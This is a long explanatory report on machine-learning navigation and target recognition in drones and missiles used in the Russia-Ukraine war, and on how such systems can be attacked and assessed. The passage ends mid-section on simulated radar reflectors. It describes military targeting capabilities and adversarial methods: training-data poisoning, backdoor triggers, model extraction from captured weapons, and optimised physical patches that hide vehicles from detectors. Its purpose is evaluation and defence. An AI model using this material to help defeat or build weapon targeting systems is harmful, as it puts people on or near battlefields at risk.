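# Threats to targeting and navigation AI in weapon systems, and how to assess them

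## How AI helps a weapon navigate and find its target

A guided weapon corrects its course after launch. Older ones do this with radar, stored maps or radio commands from a person. Since about 2023, attack drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine have increasingly used machine-learning models for part of this work. These are programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Some help a weapon work out where it is, and others find vehicles, guns or buildings in the camera picture. Both kinds depend on signals and images from outside the weapon, and an enemy can tamper with those or with the training data. Anyone who buys, fields or regulates such a weapon therefore has to assess how it behaves when somebody is trying to make it fail, which is harder than assessing it on a test range without interference.

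A drone carries several separate sensors and programs, some with decades-old designs, though manufacturers and newspapers tend to call all of them "AI". Interference that disables one may not affect the others.

### One flight, part by part

In this example, an army sends a fixed-wing attack drone against a truck a hundred kilometres behind the front. The drone is a composite, and few real types have every part described here. A human operator chooses the target area and loads a route. In flight, a satellite receiver and inertial sensors measure the drone's position and movement, with a camera and stored maps as backup. Near the target, a target recognition model searches the camera image for the kinds of object in its training data. A tracker then follows one of those objects from frame to frame. The flight controller, a small computer that moves the control surfaces and sets the motor speed,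 uses these outputs to adjust the course. The operator may watch by radio throughout or lose contact early on.

Ukraine's defence ministry describes its medium-range drones in much the same way, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. An operator flies the drone to a designated area. The onboard computer then uses a camera to work out the drone's position, looks for military equipment, marks any it finds and steers the final dive. This is an official account without test results, so it is better evidence of the order of these steps than of how often they succeed.

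The satellite receiver measures how long radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. Multiplying each travel time by the speed of light gives a distance, and four distances are enough to solve for the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error. The position error does not grow during the flight, but the signals arrive so faint that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them.

Inertial sensors need no outside signal. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds these up to estimate position. Small errors also add up, and a constant error *b* in the measured acceleration becomes a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, the position is off by 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Real sensor errors are more complicated, but they also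 grow with time, so a long flight on inertial sensors needs correction from another source.

### Finding a position from pictures

Cruise missiles could correct their inertial guidance long before GPS, using methods that involved no machine learning. *Terrain Contour Matching (TERCOM)* (Golden, 1980) describes a system that took periodic updates from the shape of the land below. The American company Chance-Vought first proposed the idea in the late 1950s. An altimeter measures the rise and fall of the ground, and a computer searches for the same profile in a stored elevation map. The land-attack version of the Tomahawk missile added a camera and compared its pictures with stored ones whose coordinates were known.

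The classical way to compare two pictures is to slide one across the other and compute a score at each place. A common score is the normalised cross-correlation,

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(bᵢ − b̄)²],

where *a* and *b* are the brightness values of corresponding pixels and the bars mark their averages. The score reaches 1 when the pictures agree up to overall brightness and contrast. It works when the camera looks straight down from high up, because the view then resembles the map, as *GNSS-denied geolocalization of UAVs by visual matching of onboard camera images* (2021) points out. The same paper names changes in weather, light and season as a key difficulty. A low, slanted view is worse still, since buildings show their sides and hide what lies behind them.

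Learned models help most with that slanted view. Ye, Teng and colleagues (2025) collected 18,000 pictures from seven types of commercial drone over 15 Chinese cities, at heights of 30 to 300 metres, for *Exploring the best way for UAV visual localization*, a benchmark from China's National University of Defense Technology. In their procedure, a retrieval model first picks the map tile that most resembles the camera picture. A matching program then finds points that appear in both. Finally, a geometric calculation uses the ground height at each point to find the camera position from which the points would appear where they do in the picture.

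The gap between old and new in the first step was enormous. Cross-correlation ranked the right tile first for 0.3 per cent of the pictures, and the best learned model did so for 62.4 per cent. The best full procedure placed 74.1 per cent of pictures within five metres of the true position. (That can exceed the retrieval figure because a neighbouring tile often overlaps enough to give a good fix.)

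These numbers don't transfer directly to a weapon, for two reasons. First, the retrieval comparison used a detailed aerial map made by flying drones over the same ground beforehand. An attacker will seldom be able to do that over enemy territory and would have to fall back on historical satellite pictures. Second, the variation in the data comes from sun, cloud, rain, night and season, not from anyone trying to spoil the match.

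A wrong match can produce a precise but incorrect position. In one example from Ye and colleagues, the first-ranked tile led to an error of 1.4 metres and the third-ranked tile to an error of 649 metres. Unless data from another sensor conflicts with the incorrect position, the flight controller has no basis for treating it differently from a correct one.

Visual navigation consists of map matching and visual odometry. *Hierarchical Image Matching for UAV Absolute Visual Localization* (2025) defines map matching as estimating a drone's global position from its pictures and a reference satellite map. Visual odometry needs no map. It estimates how the camera moved between consecutive frames and adds up the movements, so it drifts, as inertial navigation does. *Evaluation of Image Matching Methods for Visual Odometry on UAVs* (2026) reports that learned methods have recently begun to beat hand-designed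 ones in visual odometry too on standard benchmarks, although the benchmark it names, KITTI, was recorded from a car.

Older geometric methods are still in use. The American drone maker Skydio told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that its camera navigation used to work only below 30 metres and now works up to 300. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that the company achieved this with better traditional geometric techniques and a large amount of its own data. Ukrainian firms fit basic terrain matching to larger attack drones as a backup for lost links. *When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) traces this technique to American industry decades ago. Knowing that a weapon navigates without GPS is therefore little help in telling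 whether it contains a learned model.

### Boxes, scores and locks

Near the target, the task changes from navigation to target recognition. The recognition model receives each camera frame as a grid of numbers, one or three per pixel. Its layers combine neighbouring numbers into edges, edges into textures and outlines, and those into larger shapes. For many places in the image, the last layer outputs four numbers that define a rectangular box and a score for each class of object, such as 0.86 for "truck". Software then discards every box whose score is below a chosen threshold. Where several boxes cover one object, it keeps the box with the highest score and discards those that overlap it heavily. The usual measure of overlap is the two boxes' shared area divided by their combined area.

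A confidence score of 0.86 measures how strongly the network responds, and it can be read as 86 correct answers in 100 only if somebody has checked it against pictures like the ones at hand. Merlin Hipp, founder of the German firm Lancelot Systems, demonstrated a model that put percentages above Russian vehicles, up to 90 for some near ones and lower for those in the background. Hipp spoke of over 80 per cent certainty in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A buyer would instead want to know what share of real targets the model finds and what share of its boxes are wrong, both measured on footage not used in training. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told the same outlet that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot.

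Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A low one finds more half-hidden trucks and also more rubble, sheds and buses.

Targets are harder to recognise at a distance because they cover fewer pixels in the image. An object's width in pixels is roughly its real width times the camera's focal length (in pixels), divided by the distance. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a truck seven metres long covers 70 pixels at 100 metres, 14 at 500 metres and 7 at a kilometre. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly once a target is only a few pixels in size. Differences between cameras may explain why published ranges disagree. CSIS reports recognition at an average of one kilometre in combat and two in the best conditions. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) reports that a Ukrainian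 manufacturer said in May 2025 that cameras on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies through a video link, could not recognise targets at 500 metres.

The tracker has a simpler task. It starts from one region of one frame, searches for the best match near the expected position in the next frame, updates its record of the object's appearance, and repeats this many times a second. The flight controller steers to keep the object in the right place in the picture. A basic tracker does not identify what it follows, so it will track a rubbish heap as well as a tank. Designers therefore often combine it with a recognition model. In a system from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, which CSIS saw demonstrated, one algorithm tracks the target, another controls the flight, and a separate neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as the vehicle moves.

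### Who picks the target

A weapon that locks onto a target chosen by a person can use the same camera, computer and model as one that chooses its own target. The US Department of Defense calls only the second kind an "autonomous weapon system", meaning that once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

Most of the drones in Ukraine don't meet that definition. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv in which a pilot selected an old car as the target, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone flew the rest of the way alone. The software in Helsing's HX-2, a German drone, can also propose a target, and the drone continues by itself after the pilot confirms, a crew commander explained in DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026).

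Some Russian drones now appear to attack without an operator confirming the target. On July 6, 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. According to a New York Times article summarized by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza (2026), Ukrainian investigators concluded that an operator had sent the drone towards the station and that it was then meant to find its final target, probably propane tanks, on its own. The investigators work for one side of the war, but they have physical evidence: drones that had cameras, a small Nvidia computer, terrain pictures in unencrypted memory, and code listing the kinds of target, but no antenna for an operator. Reporters saw two such wrecks, though not the one from the fatal strike.

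It was probably not the first trial of its kind. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War relayed reports of a Russian drone that detected, classified and selected targets with no operator to authorise the strike. According to those reports, Russian forces were launching it 30 to 50 times a day in test groups. Developers and soldiers told Euromaidan Press that fully autonomous weapons do not exist yet. They were partly talking about reliability at scale, and nothing found in the wreckage contradicts them on that point.

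If a person must confirm the target, a false detection has to get past both the model and the person. The person is a weaker check when the video is a poor analogue picture delayed by two or three seconds, and CSIS found both problems on Ukrainian drones. If the model selects the target alone, its mistake goes directly to the flight controller.

### Why jamming moved the software on board

Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise so that the receiver loses it. Spoofing feeds a sensor or receiver a false signal that it accepts as true. The two call for different defences because a jammed satellite receiver gives no position, so the weapon can switch to another source, while a spoofed one gives a wrong position that looks normal. The weapon may steer by that position for the rest of the flight unless another sensor exposes the discrepancy. Deception is a wider term that covers spoofing, inflatable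 tanks, odd paint and anything else that makes a sensor, model or person mistake something false for real.

A remotely flown drone relies on radio signals both to find its position and to stay connected to its pilot. Russian and Ukrainian forces attack both kinds of signal. CSIS describes portable Russian jammers that protect a circle of 200 to 300 metres around a valuable object, larger installations with much longer range, and a belt of electronic warfare systems 60 kilometres wide along the border. Jamming also affected weapons with no pilot. For example, the American Excalibur artillery shell became less accurate when Russian forces jammed its satellite guidance. Hills and buildings also block the radio link to a low-flying drone just as it descends towards its target.

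Terminal guidance by camera addresses the second dependence, on the pilot. If the drone locks on to its target from outside the protected circle, it can continue the attack after losing contact with the pilot inside the circle. A Ukrainian pilot told Reuters that a strike on an apparent tank 20 kilometres away would have been impossible without such help (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025, *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*). Visual navigation similarly addresses the first dependence.

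The Institute for the Study of War found that in 2024 and early 2025, both armies turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable while their machine-vision projects struggled. The cable carries the pilot's commands where radio cannot, so the drone does not need a recognition model, but it must stay physically tethered.

With onboard AI, a weapon doesn't need a radio link, but it still needs sensor input. Radio jamming doesn't affect a camera, although the camera still records whatever the enemy has put in front of it.

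### What is in service in 2026

AI has spread quickly among drones in the war in Ukraine. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, a year in which it built nearly two million drones of all kinds. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither side was using such drones at scale, and quoted a Ukrainian manufacturer who called the technology "raw". By November 2025, Pavlov and Hunder reported dozens of Ukrainian systems, some of them installed on thousands of drones. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) dates large-scale use to 2025 on small drones and to 2026 on medium-range drones. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), a Ukrainian defence ministry adviser said that Russia's ordinary Molniya drone now had AI and that it was only a matter of time before the long-range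 Shahed did too. The institute's 2025 judgement is therefore out of date, at least for locking on to a target that a person chose.

How well the drones perform is much less clear. CSIS says that autonomous navigation raises the rate of successful attacks from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, but these figures come from interviews with manufacturers and operators rather than a trial that counted hits and misses. The same study says highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50 per cent of the time without the software, so the gain depends heavily on the skill of the pilots used for comparison. A rate that counts only drones that locked onto a target would also overstate the software's effectiveness, since many drones are lost before that.

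The reported front-line performance of Helsing's HX-2 drone differs sharply from the company's claims. Helsing told Janes, a defence publisher, that onboard AI makes the drone "immune" to electronic warfare. Kyiv Post, citing Bloomberg, reported that a German defence ministry presentation from November 2025 said only a quarter of the drones managed to launch in front-line tests by one Ukrainian regiment. The presentation also said that the company's drones for Ukraine lacked the AI components for midcourse guidance, terminal guidance and target acquisition. Helsing said it did not know of the presentation, denied a high failure rate at take-off and called the documented hit rate of the first flights "encouraging", according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026).

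DW then visited an HX-2 crew, whose commander said that the drone, like most others, is vulnerable to electronic warfare. This contradicts the claim that it is "immune". During the visit the motor failed to start at first, and the crew later broke off the flight when cloud made navigation difficult. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. A handful of flights is too few to establish a hit rate, and Helsing itself says that too few HX-2s have flown at the front for a basic judgement.

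### Enemy action or ordinary error

Before attributing a miss by one of these weapons to the enemy or the AI, it helps to ask whether the same drone would have failed on the same flight without enemy interference.

By that test, the HX-2's motor problem is not evidence of either. The cloud case is an ordinary navigation error in poor conditions. The end of the Zaporizhzhia flight seems to be another. According to The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station. Snow on the ground could cause similar errors in a model trained only on summer pictures. Engineers call this a shift in the data, meaning that conditions have come to differ from the training examples without anyone intending harm.

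After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone raid on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews changed the paint on their aircraft and laid tyres on them so that the planes would no longer resemble the stored images, an analyst told Euromaidan Press. The deception was deliberate, but that does not establish whether it ever caused a miss.

Investigators often cannot tell from footage alone whether a drone's tracker slipped on its own or was deceived. The Institute for the Study of War describes a video from January 2024 in which a Russian Lancet-3 drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, swerves at the last moment and hits a pile of debris. A tracker that slipped from the vehicle to a similar-looking patch beside it would cause this, but camouflage or a decoy might too. To tell which happened, an investigator would need the drone's own record of its boxes, scores and sensor readings, which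 usually burns with the drone.

Some failures have two causes. For example, jamming may block a drone's satellite signal, forcing it to navigate by camera, and low cloud may then hide the ground. Neither the jamming nor the cloud alone would have caused the loss of the drone. An army that records only one of these causes will buy equipment to address only that one, such as better cameras for the weather or better antennas for the jamming.

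## What an attacker could do in principle

An enemy can use jamming and camouflage against a weapon in flight, but can also tamper with the developer's training images months earlier or examine the wreck afterwards. A system's "attack surface" is all the points where an attacker can try to get in, change what the system does or take data out. The American National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, adds several points that come with machine learning to the attack surface of any computer system: the surroundings that the sensors observe, the training data, the model's supply chain and later retraining.

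A drone like the one in the example flight has six main points of entry.

| Point of entry | What the attacker needs | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Control of the target or the ground around it | Missed or false target; wrong position if enough of the landscape changes |
| Sensor | A signal that reaches the sensor and passes for a real one | Wrong position from a satellite receiver; missed or false target from a radar or camera |
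| Training data | A way to get pictures or labels into the developer's collection | Missed or false target, sometimes only with a trigger in view |
| Model file | Access to the developer, a supplier or the file's storage | Any wrong output after tampering; disclosed secret after copying |
| Onboard computer | A captured weapon, a tampered part or a flaw in the software | Disclosed secret from a wreck; any wrong output from a tampered weapon |
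| Update channel | The ability to forge an update, or influence over the data for retraining | The same error in every weapon that installs the update |

The scene is the only one of these that an army controls simply by being there. The army can paint or hide its trucks, or build imitations, without touching the drone. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study from the American research organisation RAND, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) distinguish stealth, which makes a model miss a real target, from decoys, which make it report false ones. An attacker would ideally use decoys to produce so many false reports that they overwhelm the people who check them. Altering the scene to mislead visual navigation is harder, because the army would have to change the appearance of a landscape rather than a truck.

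Satellite spoofing attacks a sensor, and it works whether or not the weapon uses machine learning. Radar has a similar weakness. Zhang and colleagues point out that a transmitter could add false information to a radar image and so mislead a human analyst as well as a model.

The model file, the onboard computer and the update channel are exposed to ordinary hacking, which the National Academies consider the most likely route to the AI in an Air Force system. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) also rates cyberattacks on AI as often more practical than mathematically computed inputs, if the attacker has access. A drone that has lost its radio link gives a remote intruder very little to connect to, so the attacker has to break in earlier, at the developer, at a supplier or on the laptop that loads the mission. The update channel is probably the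 most valuable target, because a forged update could reach the whole fleet, while a painted truck deceives at most the drones that come near it.

### Poisoning, backdoors and model theft

The standard vocabulary for attacks on learned models comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. One goal is an "integrity violation", in which the model gives wrong answers, such as missed targets, false targets or wrong positions from visual navigation. An "availability breakdown" keeps the model from giving a useful answer in time. A "privacy compromise" discloses a secret, which can be personal data or the model's own internals.

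The taxonomy deliberately leaves out conventional cyberattacks. It also doesn't cover satellite spoofing, because an ordinary receiver has no learned model to attack. A buyer who used the taxonomy as a checklist for a whole weapon would therefore miss much of what the table above lists.

Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters some of the training examples. In model poisoning, the attacker directly changes the model's parameters, which are the numbers it learns. The crudest kind of poisoning makes a model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy tests usually catch it. Targeted poisoning causes wrong answers on only a few chosen inputs, so those tests can easily miss it.

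An attacker can poison training data without touching the labels. In "clean-label" poisoning, the attacker supplies examples and somebody else labels them honestly. An army that trains its models on footage from the front gives the enemy a similar opportunity, because the enemy decides what its own vehicles look like. The National Academies list camouflage and deception among the ways to poison training data. They also warn that retraining on data from operations, which helps a model keep up with changed conditions, lets the enemy skew the model in its own favor. The documented cases come from civilian systems that kept learning after release. Vassilev and colleagues mention attackers who sent millions of emails to try to mislead Gmail's spam filter.

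A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the first demonstration, in 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The model learned to give the false label to any image with the patch. To use a backdoor against a drone, an enemy must get the trigger into the training data and later in front of the camera. Getting it into the training data is hard, which is why Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world. Getting it in front of the camera is easy for an army whose vehicles are the targets.

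Testers can't realistically find a backdoor by trial and error, because there are too many possible triggers. A ten-by-ten square of black and white pixels alone has 2¹⁰⁰ possible patterns, or about 10³⁰, and a trigger can also be a physical object or a change spread across the whole image. The National Academies accept that nobody can test against every trigger. They recommend keeping attackers away from the data and adding a monitor to detect drops in performance during use. Testers can then simulate a backdoor attack to check that the monitor detects it.

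A theoretical result shows that, without some assumption about the attack, nobody can tell a planted backdoor from a naturally occurring feature of the data. For example, if every tank in a training set happens to carry the same painted marking, the model may accidentally learn to depend on that marking. An enemy who finds this out can exploit it exactly like a planted backdoor.

Model theft, or "model extraction" in the taxonomy, means obtaining information about a model's structure or parameters, usually by sending it queries and studying the answers. Queries will not produce an exact copy, but they may be enough to build a model that behaves much the same. An attacker who captures a computer containing the model file could copy it without any queries. Vassilev and colleagues describe extraction as often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who has the model's internals can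 compute much stronger ones.

### Evasion as an optimisation problem

An evasion attack leaves the model alone and changes what it senses. Early research did this by altering a digital picture directly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, set out the usual version, in which the attacker looks for a small change δ to a picture *x*:

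maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ < ε.

Here *f* is the model and *y* is the right answer. The loss *L* grows as the model's output gets further from that answer. The size of the change is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size allowed. Training adjusts the model's parameters until the loss on the training pictures is small, whereas the attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture until the loss is large.

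Nobody standing beside a road can add δ to the pixels inside a drone. An army can only change something in the world and let the camera record it from wherever the drone happens to be. The problem then becomes:

maximise, over all *d* in *D*, the value of Eₜ[L(f(t(x, d)), y)].

- *x* is now the scene without interference, such as a truck on a road.
- *d* is the physical change, and *D* is the set of changes that are physically possible. The truck usually still has to drive.
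- *t* stands for one set of viewing conditions: distance, angle, light, anything that partly hides the truck, and the properties of the camera.
- *t(x, d)* is the picture that the camera records of the changed scene under those conditions.
- *f(t(x, d))* is the model's output for that picture, meaning its boxes and scores.
- *y* is the right answer, here a box around the truck with the label "truck", and *L* is the loss, as before.
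- *Eₜ* is the average over all the conditions that the attacker expects, weighted by how likely each one is.

This attacker accepts any wrong answer. An attacker who wants a particular false answer *y′*, such as "missile launcher" for a shed, would instead minimise Eₜ[L(f(t(x, d)), y′)]. The formula also fits visual navigation if *y* is the true position and *L* is the error in metres.

*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced this averaging as "expectation over transformation". Its best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle that a vision model classified as a rifle. Earlier computed examples tended to stop working when the angle or viewpoint changed, according to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022).

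Suppose, for example, that a drone is equally likely to arrive from any of ten directions. Pattern A raises the loss by 10 from one direction and by nothing from the other nine, for an average of 1. Pattern B raises it by 4 from every direction, for an average of 4. An attacker who worked from a single photograph, taken from the one direction where A works, would choose A, which would have no effect nine times out of ten.

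The average is only as good as the attacker's guess about *t*. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) says the simulated conditions should ideally mimic how the patch could look in the real world. But the drone's side chooses the camera, the height and often the direction of approach, so the attacker has to guess them.

A high average loss also does not guarantee a high chance of escape, because a drone takes many pictures on its way in. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a pattern worked in 99 per cent of video frames, at 30 frames a second, the model would still recognise a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. They consider that enough for clever software to follow the vehicle. But their figure is an average, and neighbouring frames look alike, so the frames in which the model recognises the vehicle may come in a clump, possibly after the tracker has locked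 on to something else.

The weapon's developer can do the same calculation, and knows *f* exactly. If the search finds a damaging *d* that also works on the real object, the developer has found a weakness. Finding none proves much less, because the search tries only some of the possible changes and may get stuck. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that were later found to be less robust than their inventors had reported.

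### How much the attacker knows

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure, parameters and training data, so they can directly calculate how the loss responds to each pixel, as described above, and change the picture accordingly. An attacker with black-box access knows little or nothing about the model's internals. They can send it many inputs and estimate how the loss responds from the outputs, or they can train a substitute model and compute the attack on that. An attack computed on a substitute often works on the real model too, apparently because models that learn the same task have similar boundaries between classes.

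Partial or "grey-box" access lies in between and is probably the normal case for a weapon. An enemy may know which public model the developer started from, or identify the camera from a wrecked weapon, without having the final parameters.

Zhang and colleagues tested attacks with five levels of knowledge on a simple public collection of images. The attacker knew everything about the model, everything except its parameters, only its training data, only its structure, or nothing. The attack reduced the model's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8 with full knowledge and to 18 with none, and the other cases fell in between. Secrecy therefore gave this model little protection, though it made the attack more work, since an attacker without the training data has to collect and label a new set. The attack changed pixels directly and the model was simple, so these results can't predict the effect of painting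 a truck, and the researchers caution that results will vary from case to case.

The National Academies are more optimistic about secrecy. They find that attacks which need unimpeded access to a model are unlikely to be practical against Air Force systems with the usual protections. But they add that an attack may transfer from a more accessible model, and that an attacker can change a system's surroundings without any access to the model. The usual protections also do much less for a drone that has come down in enemy territory, because they work by keeping intruders out of a system its owner still holds.

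### What a captured weapon gives away

By contrast, an attacker can send a cloud image-recognition service as many pictures as the provider allows and read the answers, often with confidence scores. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker doesn't need physical access to the hardware, but the provider can limit queries or look for suspicious ones.

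During a mission, the enemy gets about one try at deceiving each drone and doesn't see the model's score. If a drone flies past a painted truck, the paint may have deceived it, but the operator may also have preferred another target, or the battery may have run out. Collecting a thousand results this ambiguous would take about a thousand drones. After the mission, however, the enemy may have the drone's hardware.

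This happened to the Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Britain supplied to Ukraine. The War Zone's *Crashed Storm Shadow Missile Falls Into Russian Hands* describes pictures of one in a field with its rear fuselage almost intact, and a later video of Russian forces hauling the wreckage away. In its final approach, the missile compares images from its infrared camera with images loaded before the flight. The War Zone expected Russia to be most interested in this targeting system, because studying it could expose weaknesses. Business Insider's *Russia says it's snagged the intact parts of a Storm Shadow missile* reports that Russia announced the capture in July 2023. Former Russian deputy prime minister Dmitry Rogozin said the missile was already in Moscow, but this remained unverified.

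There is good documentation of the capture but not of what Russia learned from it. Neither article establishes that the infrared seeker survived the crash or that anybody read its memory. The seeker also may not have contained a learned model, since matching stored images does not require one. Reuters reported a similar Russian claim about the guidance system of an American ATACMS missile and could not verify it either.

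The best evidence that a wreck can disclose software is that Ukrainian investigators found unencrypted memory and code in the Russian drones they examined after the Zaporizhzhia strike. If a captured computer still works, an enemy could also test it with as many images as needed, since no provider could cut off the queries. Copying the model would give the enemy white-box access. Encryption makes copying harder, but a drone that flies alone must carry whatever it needs to decrypt its model.

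A captured model also goes out of date. Once the developer has retrained, the enemy's copy is only similar to the deployed model, and an attack computed on the copy has to transfer to the new one. Zhang and colleagues also tried spare models that an army would hold in reserve and deploy after a theft. To make three independent models, they had to split the training data three ways. Each was easier to fool than a single model trained on all the data, even for an attacker with no inside knowledge. They would keep such spares only where a white-box attack is very likely.

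### Would a simpler attack do?

An enemy may not need to compute an attack on an AI system. A common example in the literature is an attacker who makes subtle changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which requires no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. They also looked for a real product that an attacker could defeat only with a change too small for people to notice, and did not find a convincing one.

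Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed patterns for hiding objects are less of a risk to the US Department of Defense than academic research implies. An intruder in the network between a sensor and a model could alter pixels, but could also do far more destructive things from there. An enemy who can put false information into a radar image has no reason to use only the kind that fools software alone. The study covers hiding objects but leaves decoys for later work.

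Criminals seem to favour simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among these, made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without any optimisation. DARPA's *SABER* programme page describes theoretical attacks on military AI as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings.

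The simplest attack is to change nothing and rely on the model's ordinary errors. If a model misses 5 per cent of ordinary trucks, an enemy who sends enough trucks will get some of them past it. Gilmer and colleagues call this the "test set attack". They point out that many defences against changes computed to fool a model make this attack more effective, because those defences raise the error rate on unaltered pictures.

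Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's five authors, takes a different view in the same paper. He argues that for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against several models. This seems right for weapons. If a drone's software misses 5 per cent of trucks, one truck in twenty escapes, but nobody knows in advance which one. A pattern that reliably causes a miss could protect every truck that carries it from every drone with the same software.

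The objection is also limited to the rule that changes must be tiny. Gilmer and colleagues themselves count any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, and the outdoor formula doesn't require *d* to be subtle. A tarpaulin over the truck is a valid *d*, and may well be the best one while the truck is parked, but it is less useful to a crew that has to drive or fire.

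An attack may also need to fool people, depending on which mistake the attacker wants the model to make. In Zhang and colleagues' scenario, people review the model's positive detections and can look at only a small share of everything else. A false target has to convince the reviewer too, so a realistic decoy works better than an abstract pattern. A missed target usually never reaches the reviewer, so an attacker who wants to hide mostly needs to fool the model, even if the pattern would look ridiculous to a person.

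However, a computed pattern may not work for long. Once an army has detected one, updating the model against that specific example is often trivial, according to Zhang and colleagues. They estimate that developing a countermeasure takes days to weeks and sending out new software takes hours. They give no estimate for noticing the attack, which depends on luck, statistical alerts and how often somebody checks. If a drone's records burn on impact, noticing the attack could easily be the slowest step.

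## Computer experiments on target recognition models

Most research on deceiving target recognition models happens entirely in software. Researchers alter stored images with a program, feed them to a model and count the wrong answers. This costs little, is easy to repeat and can cover far more cases than a field test. But the researchers choose what the attacker knows, which changes to allow and what counts as a wrong answer, and those choices can change the attack's success rate by tens of percentage points.

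### Patches on parked aircraft

In an early military study, *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide aircraft from software that sorts through drone surveillance footage. The study came from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, working with the Dutch defence ministry and several universities. Covering a whole aeroplane with a camouflage net is slow and difficult, but an adversarial patch that fools the software might be enough, because the software passes only its detections to a human analyst.

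The team used pictures from Google Earth and satellites, and a YOLOv2 detector already trained on this kind of image. They computed each patch using 2,200 pictures of aeroplanes and tested it on 850 others. A program pasted the patch onto every aeroplane.

The experiments measured the damage as a fall in average precision. This measures how well a model finds real objects without reporting false ones, across all score thresholds. A perfect model scores 100 per cent.

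The larger patch, a fifth as wide and a fifth as high as the box around the aeroplane, cut average precision to 5.6 per cent. A patch of random noise of the same size cut it to 52.3 per cent, so about half of the fall came simply from covering part of the aeroplane. The smaller patch, half as wide and half as high as the larger one, cut average precision to 37.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent for noise of the same size. The smaller patch did less damage but is better evidence that the computed pattern works, since almost all of its effect came from the pattern.

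The starting value is 100 per cent because the team took the detector's own boxes on the unaltered pictures as the right answers, so any aeroplane it missed in those pictures didn't count. The results show how much a patch changes the detector's output, but give little indication of how many aeroplanes a real system would find.

Adhikari and colleagues did not print a patch, but they expected a physical one to work about as well as the digital one. Six years later, *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) still describes the transfer from digital to physical patches as relatively unexplored for aerial images.

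### Why a radar image is not a photograph

Much current military work concerns radar. A synthetic aperture radar on a moving aircraft or satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes at many points along its path. A computer combines the echoes as if one very long antenna had received them, which gives a detailed picture by day or night and through cloud or smoke. *SAIPAS* (Lemeire, Law and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) counts 48 such satellites at one company alone in June 2025. Its experiments, and the others described below, therefore bear more on how an army finds targets than on the last seconds of a small drone's flight.

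A surface looks brighter in a radar image the more strongly it sends the signal back to the radar. A flat plate tilted away looks dark. Three plates that meet at right angles, called a corner reflector, send the signal back the way it came and appear as a bright point. Only the side of a vehicle facing the radar gives a strong echo, and the ground hidden behind the vehicle gives none, so the same tank looks different from each direction.

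A computer calculates each pixel of a radar image from many echoes, so nobody can set a single pixel directly, the way green paint on an object produces a green patch in a photograph. A change to the image is physically possible only if some real object or transmission would produce echoes that the processing would turn into exactly that change. Researchers who edit the finished image can easily break this rule. Lemeire and colleagues point out that one earlier method put its simulated reflectors partly in radar shadow, where there is no signal to reflect.

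### Simulated reflectors and an unknown direction

Lemeire and colleagues avoid this problem by starting from objects. They simulate corner reflectors on and around a vehicle, calculate the echoes, and put these through a model of the radar's own processing. They then add the result to a real radar image of the vehicle:

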